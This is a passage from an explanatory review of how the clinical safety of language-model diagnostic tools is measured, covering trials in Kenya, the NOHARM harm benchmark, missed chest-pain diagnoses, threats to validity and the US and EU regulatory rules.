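The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions on six cases, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other models, so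 the trial supports getting a second opinion but doesn't show that a model's own reported confidence would work.

A warning system based on models' self-reported confidence might often have failed to flag misinformation. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, identified 131 answers to questions about radiology reports that contained clinically significant misinformation. Of the answers each model contributed to this set, GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher on 93.8%, Grok on all and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 61.5%.

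### What happened to patients in Kenya

Researchers have to follow patients to find out whether anyone is hurt. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did this at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a GPT-4o tool built into the record system. The tool read the notes during each visit and offered advice without being asked.

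Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered only 28.4% of the decisions to follow or disregard the advice justified, so clinicians who can overrule the model cannot be relied on to catch its unsafe or inappropriate advice.

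Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths in the trial to the tool. But even with no attributed hospitalisations or deaths among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in the rates of rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they warn against treating their result as proof of equal safety.

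The trial also shows that errors and outcomes are only loosely connected. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool at the same clinics, estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. In the trial, clinicians with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses more often, but treatment failures didn't clearly fall. Many of the patients would probably have recovered whatever the diagnosis. For the same reason, many of a model's mistakes would do no lasting damage.

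### One error rate, several harm rates

An invented example shows how much these later steps matter. Suppose half the cases in a benchmark are routine and half are hard, and a model makes confident errors on 5% of the routine cases and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Suppose also that an uncaught confident error harms the patient 2% of the time in routine cases and 20% of the time in hard ones.

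| Invented setting | Routine / hard cases | Confident errors per 10,000 patients | Errors that get through | Patients hurt per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-in clinic, careful doctor | 90% / 10% | 800 | 10% | 8 |
| Similar patients at home | 90% / 10% | 800 | 60% | 47 |
| Specialist unit, careful doctor | 20% / 80% | 2,900 | 10% | 56 |
| Specialist unit, poor review | 20% / 80% | 2,900 | 60% | 337 |

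In the walk-in clinic, the model makes 450 confident errors on routine cases and 350 on hard ones. If nobody caught these errors, they would hurt 79 patients, 9 with routine cases and 70 with hard ones, but the doctor catches nine out of ten errors. The number of patients hurt varies more than fortyfold across the rows, even though the benchmark score is the same in each.

The two rates at which errors get through are plausible. About one in ten wrong predictions in the pathology trial led to harm, strictly defined, and wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced mammogram readers' accuracy by 60 percentage points. But the table omits mistakes the model makes with low confidence and patients it would help, so it doesn't show the difference between harm with the model and harm without it, which a hospital needs to know.

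### Scoring potential harm directly

Researchers can assess potential harm somewhat more directly, without involving patients, by asking specialists how dangerous each piece of advice would be. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test this way in *First, do NOHARM* and have since updated it with models from 2026. They selected 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. They altered incidental details to protect patients' identities.

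Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and physicians helped condense these to 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. A harm counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

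A language model checks each free-text answer against this list. Its agreement with physicians was 0.804 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, about the same as the physicians' agreement with each other (0.784). Automated harm scores can be much less reliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which several models gave absolute scores and their agreement was only 0.042. The tasks differ, but checking for specific actions seems safer than asking a model for an overall rating.

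Following the advice of 20 language models and four medical search assistants could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The medical search assistants did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was that another attempt was reasonable, with extra drugs beforehand and a slower infusion.

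Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but many models working alone still scored higher than the physicians with access. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

NOHARM still measures what could happen if someone followed an answer exactly and did nothing else. Its cases are mostly non-urgent, text-only questions, so the results may not carry over to an emergency department. The automatic grader is strict about actions that an answer implies but doesn't state, which raises the harm rate, but requiring three physicians to agree on severity lowers it. The scoring also doesn't account for stated confidence, so it doesn't measure how often models make harmful errors confidently.

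For diagnosis, a simpler measure is how often a model misses an urgent condition. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* calculates this for 139 emergency patients with a heart attack, a clot in the lung or another time-critical cause of chest pain. Ten open-weight models missed between 24.5% and 45.3% of them. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average diagnostic score but missed 30.2%, while Qwen3.6-35B missed the fewest. The difference between these two models is about eight patients and could be due to chance, but a safety study should report both the average score and the miss rate.

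### Threats to validity

Zero-shot studies also have weaknesses as measures of the model's own errors.

Testing models on exam questions instead of clinical notes can overstate how well they would perform in care, because exam questions supply the relevant findings and often test recall of facts. In the study by Shin and colleagues, the models accurately answered 98.1% of questions about terminology but only 82.3% of those about how certain a radiologist's diagnosis was.

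When discharge diagnoses are treated as the correct answers, a model may lose marks for naming a plausible cause of chest pain, because the most common main diagnosis in the chest-pain records was just "chest pain". Having a panel of doctors review each record would be a better standard, but an expensive one.

Patients with the same illness may get different advice from a model, and a study that runs each case only once can't identify the cases where this happens. Two participants in the Oxford study described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

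These studies test a narrow set of diseases. In the chest-pain records, the 15 most common diagnoses covered only a third of visits, and it took 94 to cover half. A test with four possible diseases provides little evidence of how a model would perform on the rest of an emergency doctor's work.

Hager's abdominal cases, the chest-pain test and Shin's radiology reports all use English text from the same Boston hospital. When such studies agree, they only partly confirm each other, because some of the agreement comes from sharing that hospital's patients, habits and writing style.

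Training exposure is different because it mostly raises scores. A model that saw a test question and its answer during training will tend to score higher than it would on a new patient. A good score may therefore be due to memory, while a failure is, if anything, more worrying. Edited cases are an exception. A model that remembers a published vignette may repeat the original diagnosis after a researcher has changed the decisive detail, and it might do better on an unfamiliar note.

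The effect of seeing test questions during training is hard to measure. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 92.7% on public dermatology questions and 77.1% on questions from case reports published after its training. But the first set was multiple-choice and the second required free text, so the drop can't be attributed to exposure alone. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by training two models on the public part of NOHARM. Both became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation showed this pattern.

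### Reporting guidelines and regulators

Reporting guidelines help readers find these weaknesses, but they don't set a minimum standard for study design, so a study can follow them fully and still rest on one run of exam questions. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, has 19 main items for studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care. CHART, from the same year, has 12 for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Between them, they cover the exact model and version, the prompts and settings, the dates of the queries, and who scored the answers and how.

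Regulators assess a product for its intended use, so a model's general benchmark score is of limited use to them. US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, doesn't extend it to software that advises patients. One condition of the exemption is that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that this condition is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since doctors who could read the citations still followed wrong answers that seemed to have support.

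In the European Union, software that a company intends for diagnosis generally counts as a medical device. It needs a clinical evaluation and usually a review by an independent body before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management and human oversight, and it requires that the people overseeing the product be able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In both systems, a general chatbot can fall outside the device rules if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even if patients use it for that.

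A characterisation study is best used as a screen before a trial. A hospital can run 50 pairs of vignettes in a day and reject a model that ignores decisive details, without using it on patients. If the model passes, the hospital can run it on its own notes without showing anyone the results, then compare its answers with the conclusions doctors later reached. A study with planted errors can then show whether the intended users catch mistakes, and a trial can measure what happens to patients. The screen should include a comparison with current care, because a model that makes worrying mistakes may still be better than the long wait for a specialist that it would replace.

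| Claim | Does a zero-shot failure study support it? | What evidence would |
|---|---|---|
| This model makes this mistake with this prompt | Yes, if the mistake recurs and a doctor has checked the answer key | The same test on fresh cases |
| The mistake is common in a particular clinic | Only if the test cases are a fair sample of that clinic's notes | A silent run on consecutive patients there |
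| Low stated confidence identifies wrong diagnoses | Yes, for that model, prompt and type of case, if there are enough errors | The same measurement on local notes |
| A confidence score makes users more careful | No | A randomised study with and without the score |
| Doctors will catch the mistakes | No | A study with planted errors, then an audit of real use |
| Patients get worse care with the model than without it | No | A trial against usual care that measures patients' outcomes |
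| The model is safe because it passed | No | A trial, followed by monitoring large enough to detect rare harms |
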